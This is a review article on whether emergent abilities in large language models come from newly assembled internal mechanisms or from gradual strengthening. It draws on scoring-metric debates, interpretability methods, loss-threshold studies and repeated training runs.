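# Do emergent language model abilities involve new mechanisms? The internal evidence

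## The dispute over emergent abilities and what each side predicts inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. The pretraining loss, which is the average negative log probability of those tokens, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase the parameters, data and computing power. But on some tasks, a series of ever larger models may do no better than guessing until a somewhat larger one solves many of the problems. Researchers call such abilities emergent.

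Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether such jumps are real or come from the way they score the answers. The underlying question is whether the network forms a new mechanism during the onset, the stretch of training or model size in which performance leaves chance level, or whether a mechanism it already had grows strong enough to show in the output. The answer matters for forecasting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if an ability can appear with a little more training. Where the mechanism forms before the behaviour, monitoring the internals could give earlier warning.

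### Sharp curves and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most later work has used this definition. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would therefore not have predicted the ability. On a plot of performance against scale, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance.

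One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance reliably even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, rose above chance at 540 billion. The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model. On 14 other tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while the largest GPT-3 did not, perhaps because Google had used better training data.

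Wei and colleagues also found that, on six of the tasks, larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even while their accuracy stayed flat. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this into an alternative explanation: the outputs improve steadily with size, and the metric makes that improvement look sudden.

Their argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability p of getting a token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises gradually towards 1. If a test counts an answer as correct only when all k of its tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is p^k.

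If answers are ten tokens long, a model that gets each token right half the time answers about one question in a thousand correctly, since 0.5^10 is roughly 0.001. A per-token accuracy of 0.8 gives an exact-match accuracy of about 0.11, 0.9 gives 0.35, and 0.95 gives 0.60. The step from 0.9 to 0.95 is the smallest per-token improvement, yet it adds 25 percentage points to exact-match accuracy. The weakest model would usually score zero on a test of 200 questions. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the same four models average 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 errors per answer, and the flat stretch near zero disappears.

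Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, because they give credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.49 and then to 0.51 on a two-option question, the grade stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and then to 0.24. The threshold matters because Wei and colleagues had already objected that a lack of partial credit could not explain jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

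Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on four-digit addition rose sharply with model size, while the number of token edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. With enough test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The researchers also produced the effect deliberately in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only the reconstructions below a fixed error limit, an apparent ability emerged suddenly.

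The reply has weak points. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so p^k is an approximation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that token edits are a poor measure of arithmetic: a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one edit away from the correct 9724 but off by 7,000. They also list tasks, including French–English translation, on which performance jumps even under metrics that give partial credit, and they describe work in which jumps under continuous metrics begin only below a certain pretraining loss. Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than their title. They argue that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

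### Why the shape of a curve does not reveal the mechanism

Suppose the number of wrong tokens in the ten-token example falls steadily from 5 to 0.5. The network may have a single procedure for addition that becomes less noisy as the network grows. It may equally start by guessing digits from their frequency and then abruptly acquire new procedures, first for carrying in one column and later for carrying in another. Averaged over thousands of questions, the two cases would look similar. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the pretraining loss is also such an average. On this hypothesis, models learn many discrete units of ability, each perhaps suddenly, and the loss falls smoothly because the units appear in the data at different frequencies and so are learned at different times.

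A sharp curve is also weak evidence about mechanism, because a sudden jump in performance can come from slow growth inside the model, even when the jump survives a change of metric. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares a model to an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows continuously, but the chance of clearing the hurdle shoots up as that height passes one metre. Barak's more telling example is a network that learns parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The network's loss, a continuous measure, drops abruptly along with its error rate, but the weights on the relevant positions grow gradually beforehand.

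Barak does not conclude that emergence is an illusion. Many real tasks require getting every step in a chain right, and nobody may know how to break such a task into steps until some model has solved it. The jump in performance would then be unpredictable in practice, even if each step improved smoothly. This argument is about forecasting and is compatible with either account of what happens inside the model.

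Berti and colleagues, following the complexity scientists David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, want to study emergence through a model's internal mechanisms instead of benchmark curves. They would find it convincing to see a compact mechanism that explains the ability and that changes the ability when altered. They note that researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities, but have not tested most of the 137 on Wei's list this way. This standard is stricter than Wei's definition, and whether to adopt it depends partly on how one wants to use the word "emergent". Barez and colleagues also consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

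### The parts of a transformer

The models in this dispute are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. For every position in the text, a transformer maintains a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless a layer removes it. The value of the stream at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

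Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it draws on each earlier position, and adds the information it gathers to the stream at the current position. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" could copy from "keys" the information that the subject is plural. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head draws from is separable from what it copies. Training can therefore change one without changing the other. The best-studied kind of head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

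MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, passing its hidden state through a nonlinear function and adding the result to the stream. Barez and colleagues associate these layers with transforming features and retrieving stored facts.

The last part of the model is the readout, or unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the last hidden state. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the readout along with the rest of the model.

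### How researchers look inside

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run the same test at many stages of training and compare the model's internals before, during and after an ability appears.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges represent the information passed between them. Circuits are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour, and the rest may run through parallel routes that the circuit leaves out.

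A probe is a small classifier trained to recover information from hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is available. It is also expressed if the model uses it to produce its output, but a successful probe does not show this, because later layers may not use the information. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer instead of reading it from the hidden states, so careful studies use simple probes and compare them with probes trained on randomly assigned labels.

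Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its internal activations. Researchers replace an activation in one run with its value from another run and measure how the output changes. For example, they might run a model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then copy one attention head's output from the singular run into the plural run. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" shrinks, the head carries information about grammatical number that affects the output. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, since another component may supply the same information.

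### Why open models carry most of this research

All these methods need a model's weights, and most also need its earlier checkpoints. Several of the models on Wei's list were private. Schaeffer and colleagues could not even query three of the model families concerned, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released a set of models to fill this gap. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and in two versions that differ in whether the training text contains near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes saw the same text in the same order. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one per thousand steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. No other open suite in their survey offered more than 30 checkpoints for every model, and Meta's OPT offered only two. Using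 these checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues found a change that no final model could have revealed. After about 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training, accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this dependence.

OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with public checkpoints and training data. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to resolve ambiguous words, makes the usual compromise between realism and practicality. It uses Pythia for its checkpoints, and examines the heads of a 14-million-parameter model at all 154 checkpoints and those of a 410-million-parameter model at 20. The study uses the 410-million-parameter model because it resolved ambiguity nearly as well as the 12-billion-parameter model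 and was far easier to analyse.

Most abilities on Wei's list appeared only in models larger than the largest Pythia model. The internal evidence therefore comes mainly from simpler abilities, such as grammatical agreement or copying repeated text, and from small models that researchers train to study them. The claim that multi-step arithmetic develops in the same way in a model of 100 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

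### Assembly and strengthening

Assembly is the hypothesis that at the onset the model forms components, or connections between components, that it did not have before. Strengthening is the hypothesis that the mechanism exists before the onset and grows gradually until its effect shows in the output. Every mechanism in a trained model developed from random initial weights, so the hypotheses concern only what happens at the onset. A mechanism that formed well before performance improved is a case of strengthening. For example, according to Barez and colleagues, when small networks learn addition modulo a fixed number, the circuit for the general solution grows while accuracy on new sums is still near chance, and accuracy jumps once this circuit outweighs the memorised answers.

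Neither side of the metric dispute is committed to one of these hypotheses. Schaeffer's account fits most naturally with strengthening, since a steadily growing mechanism would steadily raise the per-token probability, but it describes only outputs. Wei and colleagues left the cause open, though they suggested that the number of layers a task requires may be at least proportional to its number of sequential steps. If so, a deeper model would have to form the full mechanism, which a model with too few layers would lack.

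One of two further possibilities between the extremes is that old components become newly connected. For example, one head may already mark plural subjects and a later layer may already select verb forms, but the later layer only now begins to use the head's output. This strictly counts as assembly under the definition, though only the connection is new. An observer would have partial warning, since the parts would be visible in advance.

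Alternatively, the information may already be present in the last hidden state and only the readout changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an instance from a Pythia model with one billion parameters. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint prefers the incorrect "is". When the researchers apply the readout of the final checkpoint to the same early hidden state, the preference switches to the correct "are". Between two checkpoints, the score of a token with hidden state h and readout row w changes by

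Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The first term is the contribution of the changed hidden state, the middle term is that of the changed readout, and the last is that of both changing together. In the example, the middle term alone reverses the preference. This shows that a model's output can be wrong even when the hidden state one step earlier contains usable information. It does not show that the early model could do agreement all along, because the final readout includes what was learned during the rest of training.

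The four cases lead to different expectations for each kind of evidence:

| Case | Probes before the onset | Circuits across checkpoints | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of new components | Cannot recover the intermediate results that the task needs | Key components have no role in the task at first, then acquire one during the onset | Changing those components has no effect on the task before the onset and a clear effect after it |
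| Old components newly connected | Recover the separate pieces, but not their combination | The same components, with new connections between them | The path between the components starts to matter at the onset; supplying the missing connection produces the ability early |
| Information newly read out | Recover the answer from the last hidden state | Little change up to the last layer; the readout changes | A later readout gives the right answer from an early hidden state |
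| Strengthening | Recover the relevant information early, with gradually rising accuracy | The same components and connections, with growing influence | A small effect in the right direction before the onset; amplifying the mechanism produces the ability early |

Real results seldom match just one row. A failed probe may mean that the information is absent, or that the model stores it in a form that a simple classifier cannot recover. The directions that represent a feature also drift during training, so a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Researchers have to retrain the probe or correct for the drift before they can conclude that something is new. Comparing models of different sizes is harder still, because a model with 70 million parameters and one with 12 billion have no attention heads in common, and researchers can match their heads only by function.

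Widely spaced checkpoints can also make gradual growth look abrupt. If a head's influence grows from almost nothing to full strength within a thousand training steps, the head will appear absent at one Pythia checkpoint and present at the next, as assembly predicts. Only more closely spaced checkpoints, or an intervention on the earlier model, could reveal that its influence had been growing.

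## Performance plotted against training loss and across repeated runs

Most plots of emergent abilities put model size or computing power on the horizontal axis, but neither measures how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model took less computing power to train than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, yet it can beat GPT-3 on a standard exam benchmark because Meta used more text and filtered it better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots performance against pretraining loss. If an ability appears at the same loss in small and large models, size matters only as one of several ways to reach that loss.

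### One curve for all model sizes

It is not obvious that pretraining loss should predict performance on a particular task. A model assigns probability exp(−ℓ(y|x)) to the correct answer y to a question x, where ℓ(y|x) is the loss on that answer alone. Pretraining loss is an average over text that may hardly resemble x, so two models could have the same pretraining loss but assign different probabilities to y.

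Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The models used the same tokeniser, essentially the same architecture and the same training mix of four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets, which covered six kinds of task in each language: answering factual questions, predicting what happens next in everyday situations, reading comprehension, identifying what pronouns refer to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

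When the researchers plotted scores against loss, all three models fell on the same curve for each dataset. At a loss of about 2.0, for instance, checkpoints from models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The rank correlation between loss and score on that dataset was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. When the researchers plotted scores against computing power instead, the three models followed different curves.

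On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These were MMLU, a set of English exam questions; C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Accuracy on MMLU, whose questions have four options, stayed around 25 per cent until the loss reached that threshold.

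The shared threshold is surprising because the four datasets have little else in common. GSM8K requires a worked solution rather than a letter, so learning the multiple-choice format cannot be the whole explanation. RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE improved earlier because it is easier, since it supplies the article containing the answer, while MMLU draws on a broad range of school and professional knowledge. They did not test this explanation directly.

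A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs slightly from a model whose training ends there, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each weight update) on a schedule fitted to the planned length of the run. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with its own schedule, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also largely fell on common curves. But none rose clearly above chance on the four hard datasets, so the evidence that different sizes share a loss threshold of 2.2 comes from three training runs.

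The researchers also read losses and scores off the published graphs for four sizes of LLaMA. Most points lay on a common curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed the graphs, but they could not examine the model's checkpoints. The comparison covered question answering and commonsense reasoning, where scores rise gradually, so it supports the common curve but provides little evidence about the threshold.

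### The onset under continuous metrics

If Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is right, the flat stretch should disappear under a metric that gives partial credit. Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two such metrics. One of them, the probability of the correct option, stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold and then rose, as accuracy did.

The Brier score was harder to interpret. The full score adds the squared probability of each wrong option to the squared gap between the correct option's probability and 1. It was already falling before the loss reached 2.2, so the models appeared to be improving throughout.

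Du and colleagues show that a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model getting better at matching answers to questions. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time, scoring 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, scoring 2, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second score is half the first, yet neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 requires some knowledge of which answer fits which question, and the models did not get below 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

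Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found smooth improvement in the Brier score. If those scores are divided by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the task, and only the largest model did better than that. They raise a similar objection to an earlier study in which the probability of correct answers on BIG-Bench rose smoothly. The probability of wrong answers rose too, and the two diverged only late in training. A model that gets better at predicting text in general will assign a higher probability to both.

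This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the onset on MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues did not apply the continuous metrics to GSM8K, where the scoring explanation is most plausible because the answers are long.

### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. Writing L for the pretraining loss and η for the loss threshold, and setting chance performance to 0, they express performance as

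P(L) = f(L) if L < η, and P(L) = 0 otherwise,

where f(L) grows as L falls.

This definition also accounts for abilities that seem to appear at a certain model size. When the number of training tokens is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters approximately follows the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model trained on the same number of tokens, and N₀ and α are positive constants fitted to data. The ability appears when L(N) < η, which means that

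(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞.

Taking both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Performance is at chance below this size and equals f(L(N)) above it. If η is lower than L∞, no model is large enough to perform above chance, and only more training data can help.

The critical model size is sensitive to the loss threshold. For example, with the made-up values L∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.3, an ability appears at about 10 N₀ if the threshold is 2.2 and at about 21 N₀ if it is 2.1. Abilities on two tasks whose thresholds differ by only 0.1 would thus seem to emerge at model sizes that differ by a factor of about two.

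Du and colleagues' curves bend at η and then climb gradually, though the formula would also allow a sudden jump there. Plots against model size can make such a bend look like a jump, because neighbouring models in a series often differ severalfold in size. GPT-3, for example, has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

The value 2.2 is specific to this set of models. The loss per token depends on how the tokeniser divides the text and on how predictable the text is, so a threshold measured on one corpus does not carry over to another. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

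### What a loss threshold leaves open

A loss threshold marks when an ability appears in a model's output, and both assembly and strengthening can produce one. Under assembly, models of different sizes may learn the regularities of text in roughly the same order. At a loss of 2.2, they would all have learned the simpler things that a new mechanism builds on, and would all form that mechanism next. Under strengthening, the mechanism may have been growing for a long time, and 2.2 may be the loss at which it outweighs other influences on the answer, such as a preference for option A. Du and colleagues note that a model may already fit some patterns, such as numerical addition, while it still predicts the corpus as a whole poorly. This fits strengthening, but they did not look inside the models.

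The pretraining loss is also too coarse to reveal the formation of a single mechanism. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the mechanism, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 4 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.0003, which nobody would notice on a curve that runs from 3 to 2. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against the assembly of a new mechanism.

The flat stretch under continuous metrics is more informative because it counts against the simplest version of strengthening, in which a complete mechanism weakly favours the correct answers from early in training and then grows stronger. If that were happening, the probability of the correct option should have risen gradually before the threshold. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, enough to bring the random error in accuracy below half a percentage point, so a sizeable early rise would have been visible.

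Explanations in which several parts must work together remain possible. If an answer depends on two steps whose strengths multiply, and each is at a tenth of full strength, they produce only a hundredth of the full effect. Both steps could strengthen steadily for a long time while performance stayed close to chance.

### The same loss from different data

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) later tested how far the match between loss and performance extends by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints. The models differed in training data, tokeniser, size, the length of text they see at once, optimiser settings and architecture. The architectures compared were Llama and Mamba. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information along the text in a running summary.

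They measured performance by the test loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer to a test question. It was related to the loss on ordinary text, the validation loss, by

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test,

where E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially. The tokeniser and the architecture made only small differences, and model size, text length and optimiser settings made almost none.

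Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the contrast. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a more general one. The validation loss is an average over five collections of text.

| Training data | Architecture | Validation loss | Test loss on HellaSwag | Test loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
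| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss and do about equally well on HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations. On MMLU, the model trained on educational pages has less than half the other's test loss. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the MMLU test loss by no more than 0.3.

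These results extend the common curve to a very different architecture, but they do not test the loss threshold, because they measure test loss rather than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba never beat chance, yet its test loss followed the formula as well as it did on other tasks. This smooth decline does not show that a mechanism was gaining strength before it could raise accuracy, because the test loss covers only correct answers, and wrong ones may have become more probable at the same rate.

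In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this idea the perplexity–capability correspondence. Their working assumption is that models trained on the same data and with the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities beforehand.

Models trained on the same corpus can follow the same curve of performance against loss even when the text is repeated or paraphrased. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from one corpus, using it once, repeating it many times or adding machine-written paraphrases. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation loss in all three cases. On harder tests such as GSM8K, the models were close to chance, so the researchers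 measured loss on the correct solution instead. Like the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the study confirms the relationship between loss and performance but does not test the onset of abilities.

When models are trained on different data, loss often predicts performance poorly. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that openly available models with the same validation loss differ in their scores on various tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranking of 18 reasoning models from six families by loss on general web text with their ranking on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. The models differed in both pretraining data and later training, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the weak correlation.

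Later training would weaken the link between pretraining loss and performance even if the pretraining data were identical. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular task, can also make an ability appear in smaller models.

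The correspondence between loss and performance is generally strong, but it has exceptions even when the data is fixed. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models had the same size and the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, and differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. They reached similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay had no effect on their curves, though they compared only two values.

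### Two thresholds within one task

A benchmark score can hide several steps that emerge at different points. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two steps that can be measured separately. Each sequence in the data consists of five-number vectors generated by the rule x_{i+1} = U·x_i, where U is a hidden 5 × 5 matrix that rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. After seeing enough vectors, a model can work out U and predict the rest exactly.

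The researchers cut several sequences into segments, mixed the segments together and put a label before each one to mark its sequence. They assigned the labels afresh in every training example, so the model cannot memorise them. When a label appears a second time, the model has to resume that sequence where it broke off. Predicting the first vector after the label is the restart step, and predicting the vectors after that is the continuation step.

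Both steps require the model to recall the right sequence. The continuation step should be no harder than the restart step, because the label is still visible and the model has also seen one new vector. A transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned the continuation step much earlier. Its error on the restart step stayed high, then fell sharply after about 15 million training examples when there was one earlier sequence to recall, and after about 25 million when there were five.

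Daniels and colleagues trained models of four sizes and plotted both steps against pretraining loss, which in this task is the average squared error on held-out sequences. Larger models learned both steps from fewer examples, but each step began at about the same loss in all sizes, a little above 0.1 for continuation and about 0.065 for restarting. In one test, the smallest model began to restart correctly at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. The pattern otherwise matches that of Du and colleagues, with two thresholds within what looks like one task.

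The model appears to use different mechanisms to restart a sequence and to continue it. When the researchers replaced the label with that of another sequence in the same example, the error on the restart step rose sharply at the stage of training where it would normally have fallen, because the model resumed the sequence that the wrong label pointed to. The error on continuation hardly changed, which suggests that the model identifies the sequence from the vector it has just seen. To test this, the researchers constructed sequences that all passed through the same vector when they resumed, so that the model could tell them apart only by the label. The error on the next prediction was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally.

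They then searched the trained model for a small circuit for each step by removing as many connections as possible. Out of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to restart a sequence with a squared error of 0.01, and 40 were enough to continue one with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.002 and 0.004 for the full model. The circuits had no connections in common, and each did badly at the other's step. This analysis used a single arrangement of test sequences and a model from an earlier training run, so other circuits may overlap. The steps were not fully separate in behaviour either, because late in training a label that had not occurred before in the example began to disrupt continuation too.

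The label-swapping experiment comes closer than any of the other loss-based work to separating the assembly of a mechanism from its strengthening. The label has no noticeable effect on the restart step until the onset, as expected if the model had just connected the label to the stored sequence. However, the researchers looked for circuits only in late checkpoints, so the connection could have existed earlier with too little influence to affect the prediction.

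They found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They gave its checkpoints two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, labeled only "X:" and "Y:", followed by a new sentence to translate. The model's success on the first token jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while success on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When they used the labels "English:" and "Spanish:" instead, the gap disappeared. The earlier checkpoints could already begin a translation but could not infer from the two examples that the task was to translate.

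A benchmark that counts only complete answers would have shown a single onset, when the model learned the slowest step. The same may be true of the loss threshold of 2.2 on GSM8K, where a correct solution takes many steps.

### Hundreds of runs with different random seeds

Du and colleagues trained large models, which few groups can afford to do repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They argue that a single run at each model size can be misleading, because near the size where an ability first appears, some runs acquire it and others do not.

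In one of their tasks, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, which requires a procedure that works beyond the lengths seen in training. The researchers trained 200 models at each size, and at many sizes the results formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. By choosing suitable seeds, they could produce a graph in which accuracy either rises smoothly with size or jumps. They found the same variety with 250 seeds per size on a counting task, where models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

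The most common result at each size jumped from failure to success as the models grew. The average over all seeds rose more gradually, as did the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs. A sudden jump in a typical single-run graph can therefore come from a gradual change in the odds of success. For example, if the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two sizes, the most common result changes from failure to success.

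The odds of a run succeeding changed abruptly at one point. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, learned to add longer numbers, but some runs succeeded at three layers, or two heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on longer sequences, despite almost perfect results on the lengths they were trained on.

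Random variation can even make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

For addition, the researchers also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously as the model's predictions change. The results still fell into two groups, so the clusters are not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

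To study a larger language model without training it from scratch many times, Zhao and colleagues started with the trained 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset each version's final attention layer and readout to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds per setting, but only 20 in some experiments on the larger version.

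Most runs of the smaller version scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture. At 10 per cent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another with scores of 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around or above chance, which the larger version already did consistently at 10 per cent. The loss on MMLU answers was also clustered at the 10 per cent setting, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

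Random guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means that the model was not producing valid answers. The clusters mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not. The researchers had reset only the last attention layer and the readout, so the earlier layers could still have held much of what the model had learned. The experiment is therefore closer to a model learning to read out existing information than to an ability appearing for the first time.

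### Equal loss with unequal results

Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues. Across the 80 Qwen runs, the training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak, while the loss on MMLU was clustered. Runs with about the same training loss could therefore have the ability or lack it. Every run in a setting used the same training mixture, so a change of data cannot explain the difference.

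The disagreement stems partly from how many runs each group had. Only three of Du and colleagues' runs crossed the threshold on the hard datasets, each at a different size. If each run had a 50% chance of acquiring the ability at that loss, all three would acquire it one time in eight. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the outcome depended on luck for most models of this kind, but it doesn't rule out an occasional failure.

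Scale probably accounts for more of the difference between Zhao and colleagues' results and Du and colleagues'. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, outcomes vary most when a model is barely large enough or relevant training data is scarce, and they vary less as model size or the amount of relevant data increases. Du and colleagues' three large models had at least 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on trillions of tokens of varied text. At that scale, models may learn an ability so reliably that the loss at which it appears looks fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible pattern in small Pythia models, where the same ability appears at different times in different runs, or never, and larger models acquire it more reliably.

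A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that training loss can fail to distinguish two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Every question in the training data fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second gives a grammatical question. In 80 runs of a six-layer model, with a training mixture that mostly favoured the grammatical rule, most runs applied that rule almost perfectly to such sentences, but some applied the wrong rule just as consistently. Both rules give near-perfect results on questions like those in the training data, so those questions don't favour either rule.

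This suggests that training loss should predict ability most reliably when a task resembles the training text closely enough for the right mechanism to lower the loss, and less reliably when the task goes beyond that text, as with longer sums or unusual sentences. Even though the distribution of training losses across runs has a single peak, the failing Qwen runs could have had slightly higher losses than the successful ones, by an amount too small to form a second peak.

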